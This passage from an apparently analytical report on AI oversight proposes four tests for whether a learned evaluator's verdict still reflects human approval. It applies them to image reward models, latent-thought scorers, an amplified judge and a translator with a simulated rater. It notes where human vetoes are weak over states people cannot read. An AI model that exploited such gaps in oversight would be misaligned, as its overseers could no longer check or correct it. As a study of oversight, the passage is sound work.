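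*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* argues that AI must not replace a patient's current account when the patient can take part. It also cites an ethics committee's warning that digital traces don't automatically count as an expressed wish. A similar rule makes sense for AI oversight because the people whose approval developers predict are usually available. Developers can ask them about finished results and general principles, and use predictions only for what those people can't judge.

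The medical predictors are much easier to check than evaluators of unreadable states. Healthy people can understand tube feeding and say whether they would want it, so researchers can compare their answers with the predictions. No such answers exist for most latent vectors, because nobody has ever held an informed view about them.

### Four tests for a learned evaluator

None of these works gives a rule for when an evaluator's verdict still carries human approval. The following four tests are this report's own suggestion:

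1. **Do the labels derive from real judgments?** Someone must have judged something relevant, even if it wasn't the state itself.
2. **Would the labels change if people changed their minds?** An evaluator that nobody updates keeps applying old opinions.
3. **Can a person overrule the labels with effect?** The person needs grounds for objecting, and the objection has to change what the trained system does.
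4. **Did people knowingly delegate the decision?** If they did, the evaluator has an actual agreement behind it, which Dworkin's hypothetical contract lacks.

The table applies them to four kinds of evaluator. In learning the prior, z is an enormous set of notes, and the amplified judge of z is still only a proposal.

| Evaluator | Real judgments? | Follows changes of mind? | Effective veto? | Knowing delegation? |
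|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for noisy images | Yes, of finished pictures | Only with new choices and retraining | Yes, over finished pictures | By developers; users only chose between finished pictures |
| Scorer of latent thoughts | No, the labels come from answer keys | Only if the answer key changes | Over answers, but hardly over thoughts | For marking answers, but not for approving reasoning |
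| Amplified judge of z | Partly, of small pieces | Possibly, with new judgments and retraining | Over answers people can check, but hardly over z as a whole | Possible, if people accept the procedure in advance |
| Translator with a simulated rater | Only indirectly, through training data and instructions | The rater can follow new instructions, but the translator's omissions remain | Yes, over problems that appear in the text | Only if the people concerned know about the arrangement |

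The image evaluator's scores have the strongest claim to count as human approval because everything it scores leads to a picture that someone can look at. The claim is weakest on delegation, because researchers decided to apply users' choices to noise only after the users had made them. This hardly matters for pictures, but it would matter more if developers reused people's choices about chatbot answers to judge a model's plans.

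The scorer of latent thoughts fails the first test, but this failure matters only if developers treat a high score as a sign that people would approve of how the model reasons.

For the amplified judge, the fourth test is the most important. People regularly delegate decisions they can't check in detail. Shareholders, for example, rely on an auditor, but they can dismiss the auditor if the company collapses. With z, people would have to notice bad answers to new questions, but the notes are meant to help with questions that people can't answer alone.

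The translator gives people the most direct way to overrule the simulated rater, because they can read the same text and disagree with the rater's verdict. But they can only judge what the translator includes in that text.

An evaluator could pass all four tests and still be wrong. People might knowingly delegate to an evaluator without realizing that it overrates states they can't read, and so see no reason to overrule it. They can't give informed approval to a state they don't understand, but they can agree to a procedure for judging it and keep the right to withdraw. For that agreement to mean much, developers would have to tell them how often the evaluator is wrong on cases people can check, and that nobody has measured its errors on the rest.
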